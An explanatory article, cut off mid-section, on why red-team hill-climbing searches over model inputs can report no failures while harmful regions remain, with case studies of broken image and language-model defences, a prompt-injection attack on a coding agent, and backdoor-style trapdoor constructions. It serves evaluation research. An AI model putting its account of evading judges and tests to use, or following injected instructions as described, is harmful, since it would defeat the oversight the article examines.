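# What a failure-free red-team search shows: local optima, restarts and the chance of a missed failure

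## What does a hill-climbing search over model inputs do?

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find out how it fails. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". A 2023 US executive order used the same words and added that dedicated "red teams" most often do this work, using adversarial methods. OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The model under test is often a large language model, which produces a reply to a text called the prompt. In that case, the red team looks for prompts that lead to harmful replies.

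Much red-teaming uses hill climbing. The tester tries an input, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the result looks closer to a failure, and repeats this until no small change helps.

### Red-teaming as a search

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, describes automated red-teaming as a search with a space to search in, a goal, and an operation that leads from one candidate to the next. The space contains every input the tester might send, which could be a prompt, an ending attached to a prompt, an image, or a whole conversation. The goal is to raise the *harm score*, a number that should measure how close the model's response is to a harmful one. Each use of the operation is a move, and a *neighbour* of an input is any input that the search can reach from it in a single move.

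Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, write the task as a formula:

max over x of E[R(y)], where y ~ p(· | x)

Here x is a prompt, p is the model, y is the model's reply to x, and R(y) is a number that is larger for more harmful replies. E is an average over replies, because the same prompt can produce different ones. A tester who sends a prompt once scores only one of those replies, so the score that steers the search is usually a noisy estimate of the average.

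The tester also needs a threshold score above which they count a response as a failure. The *failure region* is the set of inputs on which the model's behaviour is actually a safety-relevant failure. If the score measured harm perfectly, these would be exactly the inputs whose responses score above the threshold. A search that ends without finding a response above the threshold has produced a *clean result*.

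### The algorithm and its guarantee

In its plainest form, hill climbing has four steps:

1. Pick a starting input and compute its harm score.
2. Compute the score of every neighbour.
3. If the best neighbour scores higher than the present input, move there and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and report the present input.

*Local Search Methods for Discrete Optimization* (Ewing and Greenwald, 2026), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, illustrates hill climbing with a search for the shortest round trip through five American cities. A trip's neighbours are the trips made by swapping two consecutive cities. Shorter is better, so the search moves to lower values. It starts from a trip of length 1,099, whose three neighbours have lengths 991, 1,097 and 1,106, and moves to the shortest. Another swap gives 795, and the search stops because no further swap improves on that. In this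 case, 795 is also the length of the shortest possible trip.

On a finite set of inputs, hill climbing must eventually stop, because every move raises the harm score and so the search never returns to an input it has left. It stops only when no neighbour scores higher, so it always ends at a *local optimum*, an input whose harm score no neighbour exceeds. This may not be a *global optimum*, an input whose harm score no other input in the space exceeds. Ewing and Greenwald likewise state that a search confined to local neighbourhoods can guarantee only local optima.

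Hill climbing guarantees at most a local optimum, and even that guarantee has conditions. Step 2 requires scoring every neighbour, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them. A common shortcut, first-improvement search, tries neighbours at random, accepts the first better one, and stops after a set number of failed tries. Ewing and Greenwald note that this search is certain to reach a local optimum only if it is allowed unlimited failed tries. With a finite limit, it can stop before trying a better neighbour, and a noisy score can also make it stop too early.

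For a local optimum to be a global one as well, the landscape needs a special shape. It is enough that the score is concave and the set of inputs convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members, and a function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line joining two of its points. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, give the proof for minimising a convex function, which is the same problem turned upside down. Put in terms of climbing, it goes like this. Suppose x beats everything within a distance R of it, yet some input y scores higher still. Then y lies further away than R. Take the point z on the line from x to y at distance R/2 from x, that is, z = θy + (1 − θ)x with θ = R/(2‖y − x‖). By concavity,

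f(z) ≥ θf(y) + (1 − θ)f(x) > f(x).

But z lies within R of x, where nothing was supposed to beat x. So there is no such y.

Having a single summit is a weaker condition than concavity, and it does not guarantee that a climb reaches the top. Boyd and colleagues point out that quasiconvex problems, a wider class than convex ones, can have local optima that are not global, because the slope may level off before it reaches the top. The concavity condition does not apply directly to text, because no prompt lies halfway along a line between two others. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that small changes of wording can cause large and unpredictable shifts in what a model does.

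How often a hill climb stops short of the best solution depends on the problem. The eight-queens puzzle, which asks for eight queens to be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another, is a small problem with an exact score. Hill climbing fails to solve it in 86% of runs, according to course slides from Simon Fraser University.

### A landscape of twelve inputs

In this example, twelve inputs are in a row, and each input's neighbours are the ones directly beside it. The harm scores from left to right are 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 8. A score of 8 or more counts as a failure, so the last two inputs form the failure region. The eleventh input, which scores 9, is the global optimum.

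A search from the first input climbs to the third, which scores 5. The inputs on either side score 3 and 4, so the search stops there without finding a failure. A search from the ninth input climbs through the tenth to the eleventh and finds the failure. Inputs five to eight form a *plateau*, a stretch where the score does not change. A search that starts on the sixth or seventh input stops immediately because both neighbors also score 2. By the definition above, those two inputs are also local optima, though very poor ones. Some versions of the algorithm accept moves to an equal score, so they can cross the plateau and perhaps leave it.

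The *basin* of an optimum or a region is the set of starting inputs from which a given search ends there. The third input's basin is inputs one to five, and the failure region's basin is inputs eight to twelve. A run's chance of finding the failure therefore depends on the *start distribution*, the probabilities with which the tester draws starting inputs. If all twelve inputs are equally likely, that chance is five in twelve. A *restart* is a new run of the same search from a newly drawn starting input, which gives the tester another chance to start in the failure region's basin.

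The basins also depend on the moves. Suppose the search may step one or two places at a time. The plateau no longer traps it, because it can step from the seventh input to the ninth, which scores 3, and from the sixth to the fourth, which scores 4. Six starts now lead to the failure region and six to the third input. The third input is still a local optimum, because the nearest input with a higher score is seven places away. The search's designer chooses which inputs count as neighbours, and that choice can determine whether the same model has a trap.

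Unlike a reader looking at the whole row, the search checks only the inputs next to its current one. Slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison compare this to climbing in fog, with only the immediate neighbourhood visible. The search cannot distinguish the third input from the eleventh, because each is higher than the inputs beside it. This is the basic reason a search can find no failures even when one exists.

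The drawing may overstate how often a search gets stuck, because model inputs have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *search in complex environments* (2023), a set of reading notes on Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, warns that intuitions from low-dimensional pictures break down in such spaces, where a few directions usually lead off a ridge or plateau. Searches still get stuck in local optima, and in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents set to improve prompt optimisers ended up adding random disturbances to get the optimisers out. Searches also meet plateaus. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacker model trained by comparing a batch of its own attempts learns nothing when they all fail, because their scores are identical.

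### What counts as a move in practice

Nasr and colleagues find that most adaptive attacks on language models follow the same loop: propose candidates, score them, select among them, update the search and repeat. This loop is broader than strict hill climbing, since some versions carry forward a population of candidates instead of just one. The methods differ most in the kind of move they make.

The oldest examples come from image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, and a tester with access to the model's internals can compute the gradient, the direction in which small changes to those numbers raise the score fastest. The tester takes a small step in that direction and recomputes the gradient, keeping the total change below a limit. The neighbours in this search are images that differ very slightly from the current one. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms of this kind,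 which needed little compute, broke defences far more effectively than any person could.

Text can only be changed in discrete steps. Word-by-word optimisers work on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and each move replaces one token with another. The gradient is a rough guide to which replacements are worth testing. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to tune a string of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string has 640,000 single-token neighbours, so each step tests fewer than one in a thousand of them. There are about 10^90 possible strings. When the search runs out of steps, there is no guarantee that it has reached even a local optimum.

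Other methods use a second language model, the attacker model, to revise the prompt based on the target's last reply and the score. A prompt's neighbours are then the revisions the attacker model is likely to produce, which nobody can list in advance. *Value Probes* (2026) describes a variant that branches these revisions into a tree and prunes the weak branches. It also describes searches over the turns of a conversation, since what comes before a request can determine whether the behaviour appears.

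A person who varies a prompt that nearly worked is also hill climbing, with an informal score and a neighbourhood of whatever variations come to mind. People can also drop an idea and try an unrelated one, which is closer to a restart than to a step. This may be part of the reason for a pattern Nasr and colleagues described in 2025. They judged that expert humans routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models, whereas automated attacks had done better on images.

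A fixed benchmark, by contrast, is a list of prompts written beforehand and often taken from earlier research. The tester sends each one and counts the failures. The reply to one prompt has no influence on the next, so there are no moves or neighbours, and the benchmark cannot get stuck at a local optimum. A model can pass a benchmark simply because its developers prepared it for those prompts.

### The score is a stand-in for harm

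In practice, the harm score is a substitute for actual harmfulness, which nobody can measure directly. In *Active Attacks* (2025), the score is the probability that a reply is toxic, as estimated by a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise toxic text. Lin and colleagues distinguish searches that score the harmfulness of the reply itself from those that optimise a proxy, a quantity that is easier to optimise and tends to go with success. They add that a classifier has biases from its training data and that a search may exploit them. When this happens, the search climbs towards inputs that fool the classifier.

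A judge, human or automated, also has to decide which responses count as failures, and judges differ. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. They then ran eight automated evaluators on the same outputs. For one attack on one model, the share of the 520 responses counted as successes ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. One of the researchers also labelled by hand the 1,040 responses that this attack drew from two models. The eight evaluators disagreed on 112 of these, including 39 of the 48 that the researcher had marked as successful attacks. The hand labels are one person's judgement, but the spread between the evaluators does not depend on them.

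Moving the threshold has a similar effect. One evaluator graded responses from 1 to 5. For the same responses, counting a 3 or above as a failure gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. Another evaluator graded from 0 to 10, and its success rate barely changed with the cutoff because nearly all its grades were at one end of the scale or the other. Such grades make the statistics stable but guide a hill-climbing search poorly. If almost every input scores 0 until one scores 10, there are no intermediate scores for the search to follow.

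## Why can a harmful region remain when the search finds no failure?

Two separate arguments show that a search can miss a model's failure region. The first applies to local search, which checks only inputs close to its path. The second applies to any test based only on the replies to a finite number of queries.

### What a local optimum rules out

Suppose a steepest-ascent climb ends at a local optimum x, and x scores below the failure threshold.

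1. No neighbour of x scores higher than x, because x is a local optimum.
2. All the neighbours of x therefore score below the threshold too.
3. The climb always moved to the best neighbour, so nothing it scored on the way was higher than x either.
4. The definition of a local optimum places no condition on any other input.
5. A failure region can therefore lie anywhere among the inputs that the search did not score.

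In practice, the search leaves almost the whole space unchecked. Even checking every neighbour would cover fewer than one in 10^84 of the 20-token strings described earlier.

### Two models with the same answers

The more general argument would still apply to a better search, because it covers all *black-box* testing, in which the tester sees a model's outputs but not its internal workings.

1. Take a model A that never fails and a tester who may send m queries, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers.
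2. Run the test on A and write down the m queries.
3. Pick an input z that is not on the list. There is one whenever the model accepts more than m different inputs.
4. Define a model B that behaves exactly like A everywhere except at z, where it fails.
5. Run the same test on B. The first query is the same, because the tester has no answers yet, and B answers it as A did. The second query is then also the same, and so on to the last.
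6. The tester now has identical records for A and B and must give both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a version of this for AI agents, which are language models that can run programs. The agent chooses each action by reading a context, a list of up to L entries that each take one of k values. A tester can query what the agent would do in any context. Franco and Gershenson construct a safe agent whose run passes through k^L + L − 1 different contexts. A tester who makes fewer queries misses at least one of these contexts, and changing the agent's action there makes it unsafe without changing the tester's verdict. For contexts of up to 20 entries with two possible values each, a tester who must always be right needs at least 1,048,595 queries.

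The six steps assume that the tester follows a fixed rule. A tester who picks queries at random might hit z by luck, but *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of finding a failure when the failing inputs are also random. Each input fails with probability ε, and the answers to other inputs don't help predict whether it will. Every new query therefore has a chance ε of finding a failure, however the tester chose it, so m queries have a chance of at most mε. If ε is one in a million, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of finding a failure.

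Someone could also build such a model on purpose. Srivastava's construction uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Whoever holds the key can trigger the failure at will, but an efficient tester without it has only a negligible chance of doing so. This assumes that such functions exist and that the tester cannot compute the function separately.

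Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that "no failure exists" is a claim about every input. One failing input refutes it, but passed tests prove it only if they are known to cover every input. They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1970 that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that bugs often go undetected, especially when red teams have limited access or resources.

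The identical-answers argument applies to a benchmark, a random sample, a human expert and a hill climb, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them. The local-optimum argument applies only to local search, and it also explains why repeated runs of one search can keep missing the same failure.

### Twenty switches

In this example, an input is a setting of twenty on/off switches, and a move flips one switch. The harm score is 0.03 times the number of switches that are on, except that the setting with every switch off scores 1. A score of 0.9 or more counts as a failure, so the all-off setting is the only failure among the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible settings.

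Suppose a steepest-ascent search starts with ten switches on, at a score of 0.30. Turning one more on gives 0.33 and turning one off gives 0.27, so the search turns one on. It does the same at every later step and stops with all twenty switches on, at a score of 0.60, because every neighbour has nineteen on and scores 0.57. The run takes ten moves and about 220 scores, and it never scores a setting with fewer than nine switches on.

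The search finds the failure, which is all switches off, only if it starts there or one switch away. With one switch on, turning it off raises the score from 0.03 to 1, while turning on another raises it only to 0.06. With two on, the failure is two moves away, so the search does not test it.

| Switches on at the start | Number of such settings | Where the search ends | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
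| 0 | 1 | all-off | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | all-off | 1 |
| 2 to 20 | 1,048,555 | all-on | 0.60 |

The failure's basin therefore contains 21 of the 1,048,576 settings, or about one in 50,000. First-improvement search does worse because it accepts the first higher-scoring neighbour it tries. From a start with one switch on, all twenty neighbours score higher, so the search finds the failure only one time in twenty.

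Changing the score of all-off from 1 to 0 in the example gives a second model, whose landscape has a single peak at all-on and no failure. A search that starts with two or more switches on makes the same moves and gets the same scores in both models. It therefore finds no failure in either, even though the original model has one at all-off.

Hill climbing does worse than random guessing on this landscape because the score leads the search away from the failure. A run needs about 220 scores and succeeds from only 21 starts, whereas 220 settings drawn at random would have about ten times the chance of including all-off. Adding one move, "flip every switch", would remove the trap completely, because every climb that reached all-on would then step to all-off.

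### Why repeated runs miss the same places

Restarting the search does not change its score or its moves, so the basins stay the same, and repeated runs are likely to miss a failure with a small basin.

In practice, red-teamers see that attacker models can keep returning to the same easy, high-scoring attacks. To prevent this, *Active Attacks* fine-tunes the target after each round to resist the attacks already found, which pushes the attacker towards parts of the input space it has not explored.

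Penetration testing, or breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses, offers a comparison. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs by AI attackers. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs but never reused login credentials, so it could miss any attack that depended on reusing them. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 56% of its runs but varied its attacks more, taking 98 different paths in 100 runs.

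This matters when developers repair a model and test it again. In *ARES* (2026), a red-teaming system found failures at a rate of 63.5% in the original model and 4.3% after repair. These rates measure only what this kind of red-teaming can discover, so failures in places that neither round searched would not change either rate. *ARES* nevertheless treats the drop as proof that the repair was comprehensive and removed most "discoverable" vulnerabilities.

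### Five causes of a miss

A local optimum is one of five reasons why a search may report no failure even though a failure region exists. The others are a plateau, a region that the moves cannot reach, a budget that runs out too early, and a judge that overlooks a failure. These problems need different remedies. For example, running the twenty-switch search for longer would not help, because it has already finished.

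#### A plateau

If a judge gives every refusal the same score, the search has no differences in score to guide it towards a failure. Suppose that every switch setting except all-off scores 0. The search still succeeds from the same 21 starts as before, but from any other start it now stops immediately. If it could also move between settings with equal scores, it would continue, but it would need roughly a million scores on average to reach all-off. Allowing such moves in the original example would change nothing, because the search never meets a neighbour with an equal score.

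Testers can reward a search for partial progress, but this can mislead it. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tried this with Go-Explore, a method that keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. When used alone, a bonus meant to guide the search produced 18 findings, none of which was a real attack. The search found all six attacks known in the study when the archive distinguished situations only by the names of the tools the agent had used, but none when the archive made finer distinctions.

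#### A region the moves cannot reach

If there were a twenty-first switch that the search always left off, and the model failed only when that switch was on, the search would never find the failure, no matter where it started or how many times it ran.

Real searches leave many such switches untouched. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) finds that a model's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get around its safety training, varies with its operating state. Testing the model only in its ordinary state may miss failures that appear in others. CSET points out that red-teaming a language model alone will not reveal weaknesses that arise when it exchanges data with other services. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) express the general limit as a formula for security testing. A system that performs only some kinds of test cannot,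 except by accident, find a larger share of weaknesses than those tests can reach.

A search can also miss failures because the attacker model proposes weak attacks. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the model under test also helped to attack itself. It could accurately diagnose why an attack had failed but would not use the diagnosis to propose a stronger attack. Its apparent robustness may therefore have come partly from weak attacks.

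#### A budget that ends before any optimum

A search can run out of queries before it tries neighbouring prompts that would score higher. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method kept finding new vulnerabilities after the comparison methods had levelled off.

The number of moves in a complete climb depends on how the parts of an input interact. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) reviews the known results for inputs made of d on/off variables. If the best setting for each variable doesn't depend on the others, every climb ends within d moves. If the variables interact in pairs and the pairs form a tree, the limit is d(d + 1)/2. For twenty variables, these limits are 20 and 210 moves.

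Climbs can be far longer in other landscapes. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) describes a construction by the mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty in which each added variable doubles the length of a climb. With twenty variables, the climb can pass through all 1,048,576 settings. Steepest ascent solves that landscape easily, but *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints* (2025) gives others in which steepest ascent needs exponentially many moves to reach the peak. In Kaznatcheev and Volgering's landscape, every uphill route from one particular start is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among uphill moves helps. This is possible even though no term in their score involves more than three variables.

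*Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019) concludes that, in practice, such a search may not reach a peak within a reasonable time. It could therefore miss a failure at a landscape's only peak even though it was always climbing towards it. However, these landscapes are deliberate worst cases and don't show how long a search over prompts usually takes to reach a peak.

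#### A judge that overlooks a failure

A search can also produce a failure that its judge does not detect. If the judge gave all-off a score of 0, even a search that started there would move away from it toward higher scores.

According to Noumi and colleagues, a search can miss real failures because many red-teaming tools count an attack as failed when the judge could not evaluate the response. Suppose the judge cannot evaluate a share u of the real failures and recognises a share η of the rest. The tool then records only η(1 − u) of the real failures, or 63% if u is 0.3 and η is 0.9. Noumi and colleagues expect the judge to be unable to evaluate a larger share of real failures than of harmless responses, because when a provider blocks or cuts short a reply, the attack was often working.

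How often judges miss harm varies widely. For *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 of a judge's labels and considered 186 of the responses unsafe. The judge had passed only three of those 186 as safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, but generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites several studies, including *Know Thy Judge* (2025), in which small changes of style substantially raised the share of unsafe responses that judges passed.

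*A Coin Flip for Safety* also compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they performed close to random guessing. This is mainly evidence of false alarms, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The study's finding about panels of judges is more relevant to missed failures. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong, so adding more judges may leave the same failures undetected.

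False alarms can also contribute to a miss by drawing the search away from real failures. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this happening in Rainbow Teaming, an automated system for finding varied attacks. Its evaluator began to mark safe responses as unsafe, and the search then favoured prompts that triggered these errors.

Of the five causes, a judge missing a failure is the easiest to correct afterwards, because the search has already recorded the failing response. A better judge can find it in the records without querying the model again.

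### A possible miss is not a likely one

Both arguments prove that a miss is possible, but neither gives its probability. Model B is also unusual because it is constructed to fail at an input that the tester is known to have skipped, and ordinary training isn't designed to do this.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), Pérez-Acle proves that no checking procedure can clear every safe program, then uses a simulation of 2.2 million random programs to measure how often tests of limited length go wrong. Tests that ran for 128 steps or more produced no wrong clearances. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

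Programs written to defeat the test behaved differently. One searched for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and would perform a forbidden action only if it found one. It passed every test up to a million steps, though nobody could certify it as safe. These results do not give a miss rate for language models, which are not random programs and are not usually written to deceive a tester.

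Failure regions exist even in heavily safety-trained models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 1,315 harmful responses from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5, each confirmed by at least four of five judges. An automated attacker found them within days, and successful attacks worked within their first one or two steps. This may mean that failures are easy to find where they exist, which would make a search that finds none more reassuring. It may also mean that this attacker finds only the easy ones.

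A failure on a single input out of millions can still matter, because the share of inputs that fail does not determine how often a failure occurs in use. Franco and Gershenson's agent has only one dangerous context, but its run passes through every context, so it is certain to reach the dangerous one if it runs for long enough.

The chance that a search misses a harmful region depends on empirical facts, such as how large failure regions tend to be and whether the score rises as the search approaches them. How strongly a failure-free search suggests that no harmful region remains depends on the same facts.

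### When a clean result would be conclusive

A clean result would prove that there is no failure under any of three conditions, provided that the judge scores every response correctly.

A failure-free search can rule out a harmful region if the landscape has, loosely speaking, one peak, meaning that every input that is not a global optimum has a neighbour with a higher score. A climb that checks all neighbours and runs to the end then stops only at a global optimum, and if that scores below the threshold, so does every other input. But it is hard to know whether the condition holds. In the twenty-switch example, the scores seen in a typical run fit a single peak perfectly, so they would not reveal a second one.

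A tester can easily try every setting of twenty switches, which takes about 17 minutes at a thousand scores a second, but trying every 20-token string is impossible. Kang and Kim make the same point about computers. A memory of n bits has up to 2^n states, and checking all of them would amount to a proof, but no one can do it for a real machine. If a model can reply differently to the same input, even checking one reply to every possible input would not be enough.

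If there is a proved limit on how fast the score can change from one input to the next, a low score rules out failures within a certain distance, and enough low scores can cover the whole space. The limit must be proved because an estimate from the search's own moves can be too low. In the twenty-switch example, the estimate from those moves is 0.03 per switch, but flipping one switch at all-off changes the score by 0.97. Relying on the estimate would wrongly rule out a failure at all-off.

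Testers with access to a model's internals can use other methods, because the identical-answers argument applies only to testers who see just the outputs. Kang and Kim describe proofs that rely on an invariant, a property that is true when a program starts, stays true after every step and rules out a violation. Such a proof covers all inputs without testing each one. Srivastava analyses probes, which try to detect from a model's internal state whether it is in its unsafe mode. Testers who use probes don't have to find a trigger, but their results are only as reliable as the probes.

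## Have failure-free searches missed real failures?

Failure-free searches have missed real failures many times. Most of the evidence comes from tests of *defences*, which are changes to a model, or filters around it, meant to make failures harder to trigger. Typically, a defence's developers attack it, find few failures or none, and publish the result. Other researchers then attack the same defence with a stronger search and find failures that the first search missed.

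The longest record on this question concerns image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. The tester runs a separate search, or attack, around each test image and reports the *robust accuracy*, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The attack found no adversarial example for these images, so if a stronger attack lowers the robust accuracy, the drop is the share of test images for which the first attack missed one.

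### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a mathematical proof. In seven of them, the gradient was little use to an attacker looking for small changes that would cause an error. In some, the gradient was missing or incorrect. In others, it was random because the defence altered each image at random, or it vanished or exploded during a very long computation.

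The researchers adapted their attacks to these problems and completely broke six of the seven defences, which kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when tested on their own. The attack on the seventh succeeded only in part, leaving it with 55% accuracy. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. One of these kept 47% accuracy under attack, which did not contradict its published claims.

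These misses fit two of the causes described earlier. A vanished gradient leaves the search on a plateau, and an incorrect one can leave it at a local optimum. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs. For example, an attack that takes many small steps should do better than a single-step attack. If the multi-step attack does worse, it is probably stuck at a local optimum.

### A landscape full of local optima

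Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) describe such a trap in the most detail, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defence they studied classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the results from several layers of the network. Its developers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, had tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and reported high robust accuracy. They also had an indirect argument for trusting that result. When an attack altered a blank image to make the model classify it as a cat, cat-like features appeared, which suggested that attacks could easily follow the model's gradient.

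Zhang and colleagues mapped the score around an input in two directions, one of which pointed towards an adversarial example. The surface was extremely spiky, with many local optima (which they call local minima, because their search moves downhill). When they held the defence's random choices fixed, the surface became much smoother but still had a significant local optimum. Averaging over the random choices smoothed the surface on a large scale but left small spikes.

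They then ran a series of attacks on 100 test images from each of two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the remaining accuracy, averaged over ten runs. Each of the last three attacks adds something to the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Plain gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
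| + search on a smoother version of the model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over the random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + further tuning, including a different score | 11.3% | 13.8% |

AutoAttack found no adversarial example for about 62 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images, while the strongest attack in the table found one for all but about 11. AutoAttack therefore missed a real failure on at least 50 of those 62 images, or four in five. On CIFAR-100, about seven in ten of its failure-free results were misses.

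The table also helps to separate the causes. The plain attack already beat AutoAttack, probably because it took so many steps, which suggests that AutoAttack missed some failures by stopping too early. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from searching on a smoother version of the model and then trying the resulting images on the real one. Those images had been adversarial examples for the real model all along, but a direct search had not found them, which supports the explanation that the landscape trapped or misled the search. On CIFAR-100, the longer attack and the smoother model contributed about equally. Their contributions may depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes.

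The researchers' first attack had erred in the opposite direction, by counting failures that lay outside the defence's claim. It ran in several stages, and a bug applied the limit on image changes to each stage instead of to the total, so the altered images could differ from the originals by ten times the permitted amount. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug, and the researchers published corrected results in 2025. Their new attack saves its final images, and a separate program checks them against the original defence.

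### Are the broken defences typical?

These cases may overstate how often defences fail. A researcher who breaks a well-known defence has a result to publish, but one who tries and fails may not, so defences that hold get less attention. Zhang and colleagues write that defences without proofs, apart from those based on adversarial training, "all end up broken without exception". But a list of published breaks cannot show how often defences fail, because it leaves out the ones that held.

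The study of ICLR 2018 defences provides such a count for one conference. It broke seven of nine defences at least partly. A second count, in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), had a very different result. Gomes tested eleven published image defences on CIFAR-10, first with a 25-step gradient attack and then with AutoAttack. Nine of them lost between 1 and 8 percentage points of accuracy under the stronger attack. The other two lost 28.5 and 34.5 points.

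These figures also give a rough miss rate for the first search. For the nine defences that mostly held, AutoAttack found failures in between 2% and 14% of the cases where the gradient attack had found none. For the other two, it found failures in 42% and 47% of those cases.

The two outliers also showed a warning sign of a misleading gradient. An attack should succeed much more often when it is allowed to change the image more. Doubling the permitted change cut accuracy under the gradient attack by 26 to 34 points for the nine defences, but by only 3.5 and 6 points for the two outliers. The attack therefore seems to have missed failures in these two because the gradient misled it.

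Gomes chose the eleven for variety and for how their public leaderboard results compared with their developers' claims, so they are not a random sample. The test was also lenient, because it used AutoAttack, which later missed many failures in the defence that Zhang and colleagues studied. An attack designed for each of the nine might have found more. Even so, the count shows that a stronger search does not always overturn a clean result. Large misses were concentrated in the defences that distorted the score that guided the search.

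### Defences for language models

Language-model defences have shown similar reversals. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Searches adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attacks from a fixed list had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, but adaptive searches broke both more than 95% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge are unlikely to explain the difference.

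They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. People succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed list of attacks succeeded in none.

A fixed list cannot get stuck at a local optimum, so its misses fit the case where failures lie in a region the test cannot reach. Some of the original tests did use optimisers, but these were general-purpose and had small computing budgets, so they likely missed failures because the search ended too early. The researchers chose the twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, so the failure rate may not hold for defences in general. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. They tested whether each defence could fail and did not measure how hard the failures were to find.

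*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* compares fixed ways of disguising a request with adaptive searches on the same two models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed disguises almost never worked, and the adaptive searches produced most of the failures. A tester who had used only the fixed disguises would have found almost no failures in either model.

Another example came in August 2026 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It has an automatic mode in which a safety check replaces most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test this mode against *prompt injection*, in which an AI treats instructions hidden in the material it reads as if they came from its user. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) says the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%.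 The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this system, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts on a small sample.

Heaton, a technology consultant, argues that both numbers can be accurate. The agent made a series of decisions that were each defensible on their own but together caused the failure, and no list written in advance would have contained that combination. This again suggests that the failure lay outside what the test covered. Running each scenario ten times showed how consistently the agent behaved in those 72 situations, but didn't test any new ones.

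### The Constitutional Classifiers sequence

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have one of the most complete public records of repeated testing. They are separate models that screen a user's prompts and the main model's replies, and block exchanges that appear to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single prompting strategy that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. The test used ten questions. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total attacking the prototype (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

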